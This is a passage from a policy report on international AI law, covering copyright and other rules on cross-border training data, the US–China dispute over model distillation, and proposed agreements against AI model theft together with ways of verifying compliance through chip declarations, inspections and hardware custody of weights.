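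The US government has also held back from punishing DeepSeek on other grounds. In 2025 a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), which cited Reuters. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported that June that the administration had not published the entries, to avoid friction with Beijing. The reported ground for listing DeepSeek was its help to China's military and intelligence services, according to Collins's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by urging Washington to stop using trade and technology as weapons. DeepSeek does not appear to have been listed since.

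Putting a company on the Entity List might do little to stop distillation. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation, and the September advisory accuses it of distilling American models well after that. CNAS adds that a listing may not stop an American developer from serving the company, because the Commerce Department's export rules do not currently cover the answers a model gives from an American server.

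CNAS and the Just Security article therefore recommend that the president declare a national emergency, which would let him bar American companies from providing AI services to named foreign companies. Both propose increasing the pressure in stages, ending with full financial sanctions on the developers. The Just Security article acknowledges that China might respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, some of which the United States can barely process. The safeguards that American companies built into their services carry less risk of such retaliation, and according to the November reports they have already delayed at least one Chinese model.

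## Training data across borders

Developers gather training data from all over the world, and people wrote most of it, whereas the dispute over distillation concerns text that a model wrote. The rules that protect training data depend on what it is. Copyright covers published works such as books and news articles. Trade secret law can cover a dataset that a company builds and keeps secret. Health records, location data and government files fall under controls on data transfers, because states worry about what a rival could do with them. A hospital group's private archive of journal articles, expert notes and patient scans could come under all three.

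### What the copyright treaties require

The main copyright treaty is the Berne Convention of 1886, which has more than 180 members, including the United States, China, Japan and every EU country. Members must protect foreign authors as they protect their own, without requiring registration, and must give authors the right to control copying. The WTO's TRIPS Agreement repeats most of these duties, so one WTO member can bring a complaint against another for breaking them. Training normally involves copying, because a developer downloads each work and copies it again while preparing the data.

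Both treaties let countries make exceptions that pass a three-step test. An exception must:

- cover only certain special cases;
- not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work;
- not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

The Berne Convention applied the three-step test only to copying. Ricketson's *WIPO Study on Limitations and Exceptions of Copyright and Related Rights* (2003) describes how it became a "horizontal" rule, which later treaties apply to other rights.

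In 2000 a WTO panel used the test to rule against an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel did not consider the exemption a special case because it covered most bars and restaurants. The United States paid European musicians' organisations $3.3 million for three years of use and never changed the law.

An exception for AI training could fail for a similar reason, since it lets a whole industry copy entire works. Its defenders would reply that it serves one narrow purpose, finding patterns. They would find the second step harder to satisfy now that publishers sell training licences, because free copying may take away a normal source of income. No WTO member appears to have challenged another's exception for AI training.

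### Four national rules

The Berne Convention leaves the details of copyright protection to national law. Under Article 5(2), protection is "governed exclusively by the laws of the country where protection is claimed" (text reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *1971 revision of Berne*). In practice, courts judge copying by the law of the country where it happened. A French novelist who objects to copying on a server in Tokyo must therefore rely on Japanese law.

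| Place | May a company train on a published book without permission? | Can the author opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Usually, if it had lawful access | Yes, in a form that machines can read |
| Japan | Usually, unless the copying unreasonably harms the owner | No |
| United States | Depends on the facts of each case | No general right |
| China | Unsettled | No general right |

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows "text and data mining", the automated analysis of works to find patterns, unless the copyright owner has opted out. Owners cannot opt out of a separate exception for research organisations. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) examines a case in which a Hamburg court relied on the research exception to let LAION, a German non-profit, build a large dataset of links to pictures. Companies can then train AI models on such a dataset, although they could not have used the research exception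 themselves.

In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave his opinion in the court's first case on generative AI, in which a Hungarian publisher had sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar thought the data-mining exception generally permits training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he found that it passes the three-step test. His opinion does not bind the judges, and he advised them not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists two more Hungarian cases on generative AI before the court.

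Szpunar's conditions, as set out in Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), bar developers from taking works from obvious pirate sites or getting around technical barriers. Developers must also respect opt-outs, including those in robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website to avoid. In practice the opt-out works poorly. Creative Commons complains in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard and that developers ignore existing signals. It proposes an EU register of opt-outs. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since said they will honour a common robots.txt signal against training.

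Japan's law is more generous to developers. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its copyright act has let anyone, including companies, copy a work for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. These purposes include data analysis, even if the author objects. The article doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. One example in official guidance is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The exception also doesn't cover training a model in order to reproduce a particular author's expression.

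American judges decide case by case whether copying is "fair use", considering mainly its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use. One of them, William Alsup, also found that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and that a court approved the deal in July 2026. The other judge, Vince Chhabria, who later presided over Linwei Ding's trial, ruled for Meta because the authors had shown little harm to their sales. But he warned that such training would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

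The first American appeals court to consider the question ruled against a developer, Ross Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Ross had built a legal search tool using material derived from the summaries of court rulings in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports, and distinguished the tool from generative AI.

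Lawyers disagree about how far that ruling reaches. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects it to hurt chatbot makers. Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court was wrong to protect the summaries at all. Mills reads the ruling very broadly, as excluding fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. If other courts adopted that reading, most developers would have to pay for licences. Authors' and newspapers' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

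China's copyright law lists the uses that don't require permission, and AI training does not appear to be among them. The 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to use lawfully sourced data and respect intellectual property. The courts have been more lenient about training than about outputs. In 2024 a court in Hangzhou held an AI platform liable for helping users make pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, but suggested that judges should be more tolerant of copying during training than of infringing outputs.

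### One book in three countries

Suppose a French novelist puts her book on a website whose robots.txt file bars AI companies. A company copies the book onto a server in the United States, trains a model on it in Japan and sells access to the model in Germany.

1. American law governs the scraping. Ignoring robots.txt does not by itself make the copying unfair. If the company broke through a technical barrier, it might violate a separate American law, which Canadian news publishers invoked in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026, according to Mills. Taking the book from a pirate site would also weaken its defence.
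2. Japanese law governs the training and probably permits it. The novelist's opt-out has no effect there.
3. German law governs only what happens in Germany. If the model runs in Japan and customers receive only its answers, the novelist needs an answer that reproduces her text. The data-mining exception would not excuse such an answer, because it covers copying for analysis but not what a model later produces, as Rosati (2024), in *Infringing AI*, explains.

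The novelist would have a stronger case if the company moved the model to a German data centre, because the weights might count as a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, which they had memorised. A week earlier, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, the High Court in London had ruled that a model is not an infringing copy of pictures it does not store. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any had happened in Britain.

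The novelist could therefore lose in all three countries, although her opt-out would have given her a claim if the company had copied the book in Germany. She would also have to find out where the company's servers were, which developers rarely disclose.

### The EU's attempt to reach training abroad

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs. *Recital 106*, an explanatory paragraph of the act, applies this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. The rule is meant to keep developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker rules elsewhere, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*.

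Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, asks whether a company can release a model in the EU if it obeyed the copyright law of the country where it trained the model. A recital in the AI Act cannot create a duty on its own, and EU copyright law does not normally apply to copying in Japan. A developer that trained its model in Japan could therefore argue that a policy of complying with EU law imposes no obligations on training there. *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (MLex, 2025) reports that Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity. Copyright experts consulted by Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, suggested that applying EU rules to training elsewhere might also conflict with copyright treaties.

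The EU's best defense of the rule is that it sets a condition for selling in the EU market, as the EU does for imported cars. On this reading, the rule doesn't change Japanese copyright law or give the novelist a right to sue over copying in Japan. That makes it easier to defend but less useful to her, since any fine would go to public funds. The EU's code for AI developers is also voluntary, and Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on copyright.

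### When a dataset is a trade secret

A collection of public material can be a trade secret if the combination itself is not generally known. Competitors can read any given web page, but they do not know which billion pages a developer kept, how it scored them or how much code it mixed with ordinary text. A plain copy of a public archive would not qualify. Answers that a developer pays doctors or programmers to write are a clearer case, because nobody else has seen them.

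The owner must also take reasonable steps to keep the dataset secret, which is difficult when thousands of contractors work on it. In June 2025 reporters found that Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, had kept confidential project files for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open.

Disclosure rules can reveal part of a dataset too. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template includes a field where large companies are to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. A rival would learn the main sources from this list but not how the developer filtered them.

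Copyright gives training data limited protection. The copyright treaty of the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 1996) protects a creative selection or arrangement of data but not the data itself. The EU adds a separate 15-year database right for companies that invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting data. These companies can stop others from extracting a substantial part of the database, even if it is public.

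The EU's database right protects databases that took substantial investment to make, but in 2004 the EU's highest court ruled that money spent creating the data does not count towards that investment. Collecting a million existing photographs might therefore earn the right, while generating a million answers with a model probably would not. The right is also reserved for European makers, so an American parent company cannot claim it. WIPO considered a worldwide database treaty in 1996, but governments never adopted one.

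### Controls on sensitive data

The United States and China each restrict exports of sensitive data under their own laws. An American rule in force since 8 April 2025 limits transfers to six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It applies when the data transferred over twelve months exceeds a set amount, for example genetic data on more than 100 Americans, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or health data on more than 10,000 people. The rule covers some data about government sites and staff in any amount.

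Companies may not sell such data to buyers in those countries or under their control. To hire staff or suppliers there who will have access to the data, companies must meet security requirements. The restrictions apply even if the names are removed or the files are encrypted, and deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The rule gives the example of a chatbot trained on bulk health data. Licensing it to a Chinese parent company can be a violation if the chatbot can reproduce the records. But the rule exempts personal information that is already widely available to the public, so it does little to stop a foreign company from scraping the open web.

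China requires a government security assessment before a company exports "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. It also requires one if, within a year, a company exports ordinary personal data on more than a million people or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. Chinese companies also need permission to hand data stored in China to foreign courts or police, which makes it harder for an American court to examine what a Chinese developer trained on.

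Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send driving videos abroad for training, and that the United States would not let it train in China. No treaty coordinates the two countries' controls. Several trade agreements, including the CPTPP and the USMCA, commit their members to letting companies move data across borders, though with exceptions that allow for security measures.

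### The charge of double standards

Many authors find it hypocritical that AI companies train on other people's work without permission and then object when rivals train on their models' answers. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that freedom to train on copyrighted works was a matter of national security, and a year later it accused DeepSeek of free-riding. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross, before losing its appeal, also argued that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. Governments face a similar charge of hypocrisy. President Trump said in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from, and that China did not pay.

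AI companies reply that they read pages that publishers had made public, while the distillers allegedly used false accounts after being denied access. The difference is real, but the companies' own conduct weakens their argument. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, and publishers complain that developers ignore their opt-outs.

They also argue that distillation produces a direct substitute for the original product, whereas training a model on novels does not. The ruling against Ross gives this some support, because Ross used Thomson Reuters' material to compete with the company. But novelists and journalists also fear that models will produce substitutes for their work, and Chhabria took that fear seriously. Copyright law also gives a novelist a stronger claim than a developer, because it protects her text but probably not a model's answers.

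A developer can defend its own training and still object to fraud and broken contracts without contradiction. Calling distillation theft merely because one model learned from another's outputs is much harder to justify. Developers who want governments to treat such learning as theft would strengthen authors' case against the developers' own training.

### Whether a common rule is coming

WIPO has hosted discussions on AI and intellectual property since 2019 but does not appear to be negotiating a treaty on training data. No trade agreement under negotiation appears to include rules on such data. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris in May and reaffirmed that data should flow freely with respect for privacy, security and intellectual property, including trade secrets, but their declaration sets no rule for training.

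The EU may first change its own law. In March the European Parliament voted for a "permanent" solution on AI and copyright, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was seeking views on the subject. In November Germany and ten other member states called for new rules, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

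The proposals differ on who should pay. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that developers pay creators collectively, because individual licences mostly benefit the largest publishers. Biga's *The Battle for Data* (2026), which Meta funded, defends the existing opt-out if the EU standardises it, and argues that easier access to data always reduces the direct benefits to its owners.

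Countries such as Japan that attract developers with generous copyright exceptions have little reason to accept a stricter world standard. A revision of the Berne Convention needs a unanimous vote, so Japan alone could block one.

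## Proposed agreements on AI theft and how they could be checked

A worldwide rule on training data needs the consent of governments that benefit from the current differences between countries' rules. An agreement against stealing AI models could start with only the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models. The two countries' presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI. They agreed to talk about its dangers, but nothing they have published deals with theft.

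### What the summits of 2026 produced

The official record does not support claims by some news aggregators that the United States and China signed an AI pact at the Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May. The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) names two new boards, for trade and investment, as the joint institutions that both governments confirmed.

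The US and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

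Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments formally set up the dialogue and agreed to open a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. China's summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describe both steps in almost the same words. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

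Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. By mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could be useful if criminals stole a dangerous model, since both governments would want to know. It would be less useful if Washington suspected Beijing of the theft, because a warning would mostly reveal to Beijing that the theft had been detected.

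The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told an American television channel the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention weapons or a joint promise. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

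Theft, distillation and intellectual property do not appear in the May fact sheet, in China's list of September outcomes or in its account of the November meeting. Press reports on the American fact sheet from September do not mention them either. Yet China was publicly rejecting the American accusation of distillation two weeks before the Washington summit, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported, and American officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

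### What the main proposals would do about theft

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare advanced AI to nuclear technology. Under their nonproliferation plan, states would track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into models to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and rogue states. They think the United States and China share an interest in this, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the number of nuclear powers.

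The same strategy relies on the great powers spying on each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a state that sees a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI to sabotage the rival's project, and they expect the fear of sabotage to deter every state from trying to gain such power. A state needs to know what its rival is building in order to sabotage it, so a complete ban on AI espionage would undermine the strategy.

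The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, wants a much stricter treaty. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

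The draft aims to stop AI development, so theft matters mainly as a way around its limits. Its limit on unregistered chips would help catch some thieves. A stolen trillion-parameter model needs the memory of at least 25 H100s at two bytes per parameter, so whoever runs it would have to register those chips. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on 13, which is below the limit.

A more modest idea is an AI version of the 2015 pledge, in which each government would promise not to steal model weights or research secrets to help its companies. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested something close to this for the new dialogue, with the two governments defining "red lines" on several subjects, including model theft. A new pledge could be ready quickly, but without further terms it would have the same gaps on contractors, purpose and proof as the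 old one.

The governments could also agree on security standards against third parties, without accusing each other. Each would require its own developers to withstand attacks by criminals and terrorists, and the two would exchange advice on how to test this. This option is closest to what Bessent described in May. It would do little to stop an American or Chinese intelligence agency, although defenses against criminals would also make an agency's work somewhat harder.

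| Proposal | Effect on theft | What the parties would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Keeps weights from terrorists and rogue states; accepts spying between great powers | Where chips are and how developers guard weights |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Leaves fewer powerful models to steal, and limits where a thief could run them | Chips, training runs and some research |
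| AI version of the 2015 pledge | Bans theft by governments for their companies | Who ordered a theft, and for whom |
| Shared security standards | Makes theft by criminals and terrorists harder | Security tests, which each government could run at home |

### Why a state that gains from theft might sign

China is usually the example of a state that would lose from a ban, because American developers are ahead and have more to steal. A government in that position compares three things:

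**losses avoided + benefits received > gains given up**

Suppose stealing American AI secrets is worth $10 billion a year to China, while foreign theft from Chinese developers costs it $3 billion and the risk that terrorists will use a stolen model costs it another $2 billion. An effective ban would leave China $5 billion a year worse off, so the United States would have to offer benefits worth at least that much. If Chinese developers nearly caught up, the gain from stealing might fall to $6 billion and the loss from foreign theft rise to $5 billion. China would then be better off with a ban even if the United States offered nothing in return.

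Fear of third parties is the easiest of these motives to build an agreement on. A criminal group with a stolen model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and neither government could count on deterring it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander call that announcement the turning point for the effort to restart the AI talks.

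China is less worried about losing its own models because its companies publish the weights of so many. They still have research secrets, and some, including Alibaba, have kept some of their strongest models closed. If more companies did the same, Beijing would have more reason to want protection against theft.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for offering benefits in exchange for commitments. It promised countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power. The United States could offer chips or access to its models, but neither is easy to trade now. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and its programme for defending software with the model includes 150 organisations in 15 countries but no Chinese ones. Triolo calls Chinese access to American models "politically radioactive". Bessent said in November that Chinese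 companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could buy with a licence. Beijing might therefore place little value on an offer of slightly better chips.

These calculations assume that both sides keep the agreement. But a government would gain even more by signing and continuing to steal, unless the other side could find out.

### The case against an agreement and the place of open weights

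MacCarthy and Schonander think negotiating over any of this now would be a mistake. They want technical experts to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. They point to November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They believe each leader did so for his own reasons and that the policy required no bargaining. A demand for rules on theft could turn a useful meeting of engineers into another trade dispute, as politics did to an American-Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024.

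The argument for parallel action is persuasive for hacking tools and biological weapons, where both countries want the same outcome. It doesn't apply well to theft, because each government already has reasons to stop thefts from its companies but little reason to stop thefts that benefit them. Parallel action would therefore do little to reduce theft. MacCarthy and Schonander would accept a separate negotiation for export controls, and theft probably needs one too.

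The current American administration may not want any binding agreement. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. A bilateral promise on theft would be much narrower than a world AI authority, but any proposal for an independent inspector would have to overcome that objection.

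People who favour open weights object to nonproliferation for a different reason. A treaty that treats every powerful set of weights as dangerous material would make publishing them a breach, and would mainly benefit the few companies that already sell closed models. Nobody can steal a model that its developer has published. Researchers can study it, small companies can adapt it, and a hospital in a poor country can run it without sending patients' records abroad or fearing that the US government will cut off access.

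Defenders of nonproliferation answer that publication is irreversible and that anyone can strip out a published model's safeguards. An agreement against theft does not have to settle this dispute, because it can be limited to weights that developers choose to keep secret. But an agreement meant to keep dangerous models from terrorists has to address publication, because a downloaded model would be about as useful to them as a stolen one.

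Getting China to agree to limits on publication would also be hard. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure for such limits as a way of holding back its companies, which rely on open models to spread their technology at home and abroad. American policy also favors open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration credited them with "geostrategic value".

### Checking declared chips and training runs

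Suppose the United States and China agreed to keep their most capable closed models at declared sites and train new ones only there. Checking compliance would work roughly as follows.

1. Each government declares its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and the models that run on them. Instead of handing over weights, the developer gives a hash of the file, a short code computed from it. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights.
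2. Each government compares the other's declaration with what it can see from outside. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, counting cooling and other equipment at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Satellites can see the power lines and cooling towers, and chipmakers' sales records show roughly how many chips should exist.
3. Inspectors visit. They count racks, compare serial numbers with the declaration and look at how the building connects to outside networks.
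4. The chips' own records show what they have been computing.

The last step is the least developed. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind model, describes how it might work. While a model trains, each chip would occasionally store a hash of the weights it is working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer which run they came from. They would then repeat short stretches of that run and see whether the results match.

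Inspectors would not have to examine many chips. If a share *f* of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and inspectors pick *n* at random, then

**chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>**

If 1% of the chips at a site were used in a violation, checking 300 chips at random would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. The checks cover only chips the inspectors know about, so a government that kept smuggled chips in a hidden warehouse would pass every check at its declared sites.

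This system is designed to find large training runs and is much less useful for finding a stolen model. A trillion-parameter model could fit on 25 chips, which together draw about 35 kilowatts, less than a supermarket uses, so no satellite would detect them.

### Keeping weights in hardware custody

Hardware can also make weights harder to steal. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key only to approved chips. Before a chip receives the key, it has to send a signed report of the software it is running, a step known as attestation. The chip then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. An intruder who copies the file from a disk gets only the encrypted version. Nvidia has sold chips with basic features of this kind since the H100.

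A developer can also slow theft by limiting how much data may leave a building, because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. A site that generates 5 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, needs to send out 20 gigabytes a day. If the network equipment allowed no more than that, smuggling out two terabytes of weights would take 100 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance, leaving none for customers. The limit works less well for the busiest services, which generate far more text, unless the developer spreads them over many separately limited sites.

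An international agreement might give a neutral body part of the key, so that nobody could move a model to a new site without that body's knowledge. This would make the declarations much more reliable. But it would also let outsiders switch off a model that an army or a health service depended on, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept.

Protected chips are also weakest against someone who physically has them. In 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors, in an attack they named TEE.fail. They had to attach a device to the machine's memory, which a remote hacker can't do but a government can do to any server on its own territory. Protected hardware is therefore a good defence against remote theft, but it does little to guarantee how a state treats machines it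 controls.

### How inspections expose secrets

Inspections to check an agreement against AI theft would reveal secrets that the parties fear losing. A Chinese inspector counting chips in an American data centre would also see how the developer had arranged and connected them, which is much of what Linwei Ding stole from Google. An inspector checking a training record would learn the settings that made the run succeed.

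Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a tradeoff between openness and security has blocked most attempts to limit weapons. An agreement needs enough openness for each side to see that the other is complying, but a rival can use the same openness to learn where to strike or how to catch up. If proving compliance requires more openness than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer to arm less. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War, cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

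Iraq shows that the fear of inspections being used for spying can be justified. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the UN's weapons inspectors through the 1990s, partly because it thought they were helping its enemies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Coe and Vaynman's argument applies well to AI. Much of what makes an AI developer successful is information that an inspector could learn while checking compliance, whereas a weapons inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one. Even talks can reveal useful information. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials defended the new AI talks on the ground that they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, a justification that Chinese officials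 can also read.

Governments have found partial ways around the problem. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende uranium plant, saying it had to protect its technology, and would not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see the machines in full. The two sides agreed that inspectors would check the surrounding equipment and the material going in and out. Inspectors of AI facilities could similarly count chips, measure power and check cables while screens hid the layout.

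Another method is to have a machine inspect sensitive information and report only the result. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and UN nuclear experts developed devices that would measure a warhead component and show a green or red light without revealing its design. The devices worked in demonstrations, but no government ever used them to check an agreement. A sealed computer could check AI training in the same way, for example by reading a training record and reporting only whether the run stayed below a limit. But the host country would worry that the computer secretly stored what it read, and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it.

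Limits on chips are a more promising subject for a first agreement than limits on methods, because inspectors can count chips while learning fairly little else. To find out whether a research team has used a forbidden technique, they have to read its code.

### Why spying is harder to check than computing

AI theft is harder to monitor than a large training run, which needs a large power supply, thousands of chips and several months. A theft may need only a few people with laptops, working through a rented server in a third country. No inspector could search every intelligence agency, and no agency would let one try, since its computers also hold records of all its other work.

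An agreement could instead check how stolen technology is used. Suppose an American developer accuses a Chinese company of running a stolen model. With records of the kind Shavit describes, the company could clear itself by letting a neutral expert repeat parts of its training run and confirm that the run leads to the weights it uses. A thief would have no such record, and forging a convincing one would be expensive because it would require most of the computing used in a real training run.

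Distillation needs a different test, since a company that trained on the answers of a rival's model has a genuine training record. The model's owner could hash short passages from the answers it sent to suspicious accounts, and the accused company could hash its training data in the same way. A sealed computer would count the matches, so neither side would see the other's text. A few matches would prove nothing, because people post chatbots' answers online, but millions of matches from the same accounts would be hard to explain innocently.

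A company could defeat the test by having another model reword every answer. It could also withhold the suspicious data, although the expert might notice that training on the remaining data did not reproduce the model.

None of these tests would find a copy of the weights that an intelligence agency keeps on its own machines. Research secrets are almost as hard to trace. Once engineers know that a method works, they can redo the experiments and produce genuine records of having discovered it. Agreements can therefore do much more about stolen technology when a company sells a product based on it than when a government keeps it to itself.

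### A model clause

A clause for an agreement between the United States and China could try to use that difference. This version is a political commitment:

> 1. Neither government will copy model weights that a developer in the other country keeps secret, for any purpose, or direct, pay for or knowingly help others to do so. Altered and compressed copies count as copies.
> 2. Neither government will give research secrets taken from the other country's developers to any company, or knowingly let a company use them.
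> 3. Each government will forbid unauthorised distillation that uses false identities, stolen credentials or other means of getting around a refusal of access, and will act against companies on its territory that do it.
> 4. A government that receives a complaint will secure the relevant records and answer within 30 days. If the two governments disagree, three experts will examine the evidence in confidence and report within 90 days. Each government will name one expert, and those two will choose the third.
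> 5. If the experts uphold the complaint and the conduct continues, the complaining government may suspend benefits listed in an annex, in proportion to the harm.
> 6. Either government may leave with twelve months' notice. Duties concerning weights and secrets taken before it leaves will continue.

### Testing the clause on real disputes

The definitions work best for weights, since a file either is or isn't a copy. Published weights fall outside the clause. "Research secrets" would have to meet the three conditions in the WTO's TRIPS Agreement, and the two sides would still argue over what an engineer may remember. For distillation, the test is how a company got a model's answers, which avoids the question of whether those answers are property. The clause would cover the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported, but not xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, which Elon Musk has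 admitted, unless someone showed that xAI had evaded a refusal. An American developer might find that too lenient, because the clause would also exclude a company that openly bought answers and broke the contract.

The 2015 pledge relied on the thief's own account of its purpose. The first two paragraphs deal with purpose in different ways. The first bans copying weights, with no exception for national security, because a stolen model is a working tool and each further copy is another that criminals might steal. The second lets a government spy on research secrets but not pass on the results. This allows the kind of monitoring that *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on, such as finding out how large a rival's next model will be. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would probably still resist the first paragraph, since having a rival's model helps them find its weaknesses.

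The clause makes states responsible for more than general international law does. "Pay for" covers a ministry that buys weights that a contractor such as i-Soon has already stolen, a purchase that would not clearly make the state responsible under the ordinary rules. The third paragraph also makes each government responsible for failing to act. In the distillation dispute, the United States would have to prove only that the campaigns took place and that China failed to stop them once told. The duty applies to both governments, so the United States would have to investigate American companies that China accused of distilling closed Chinese models.

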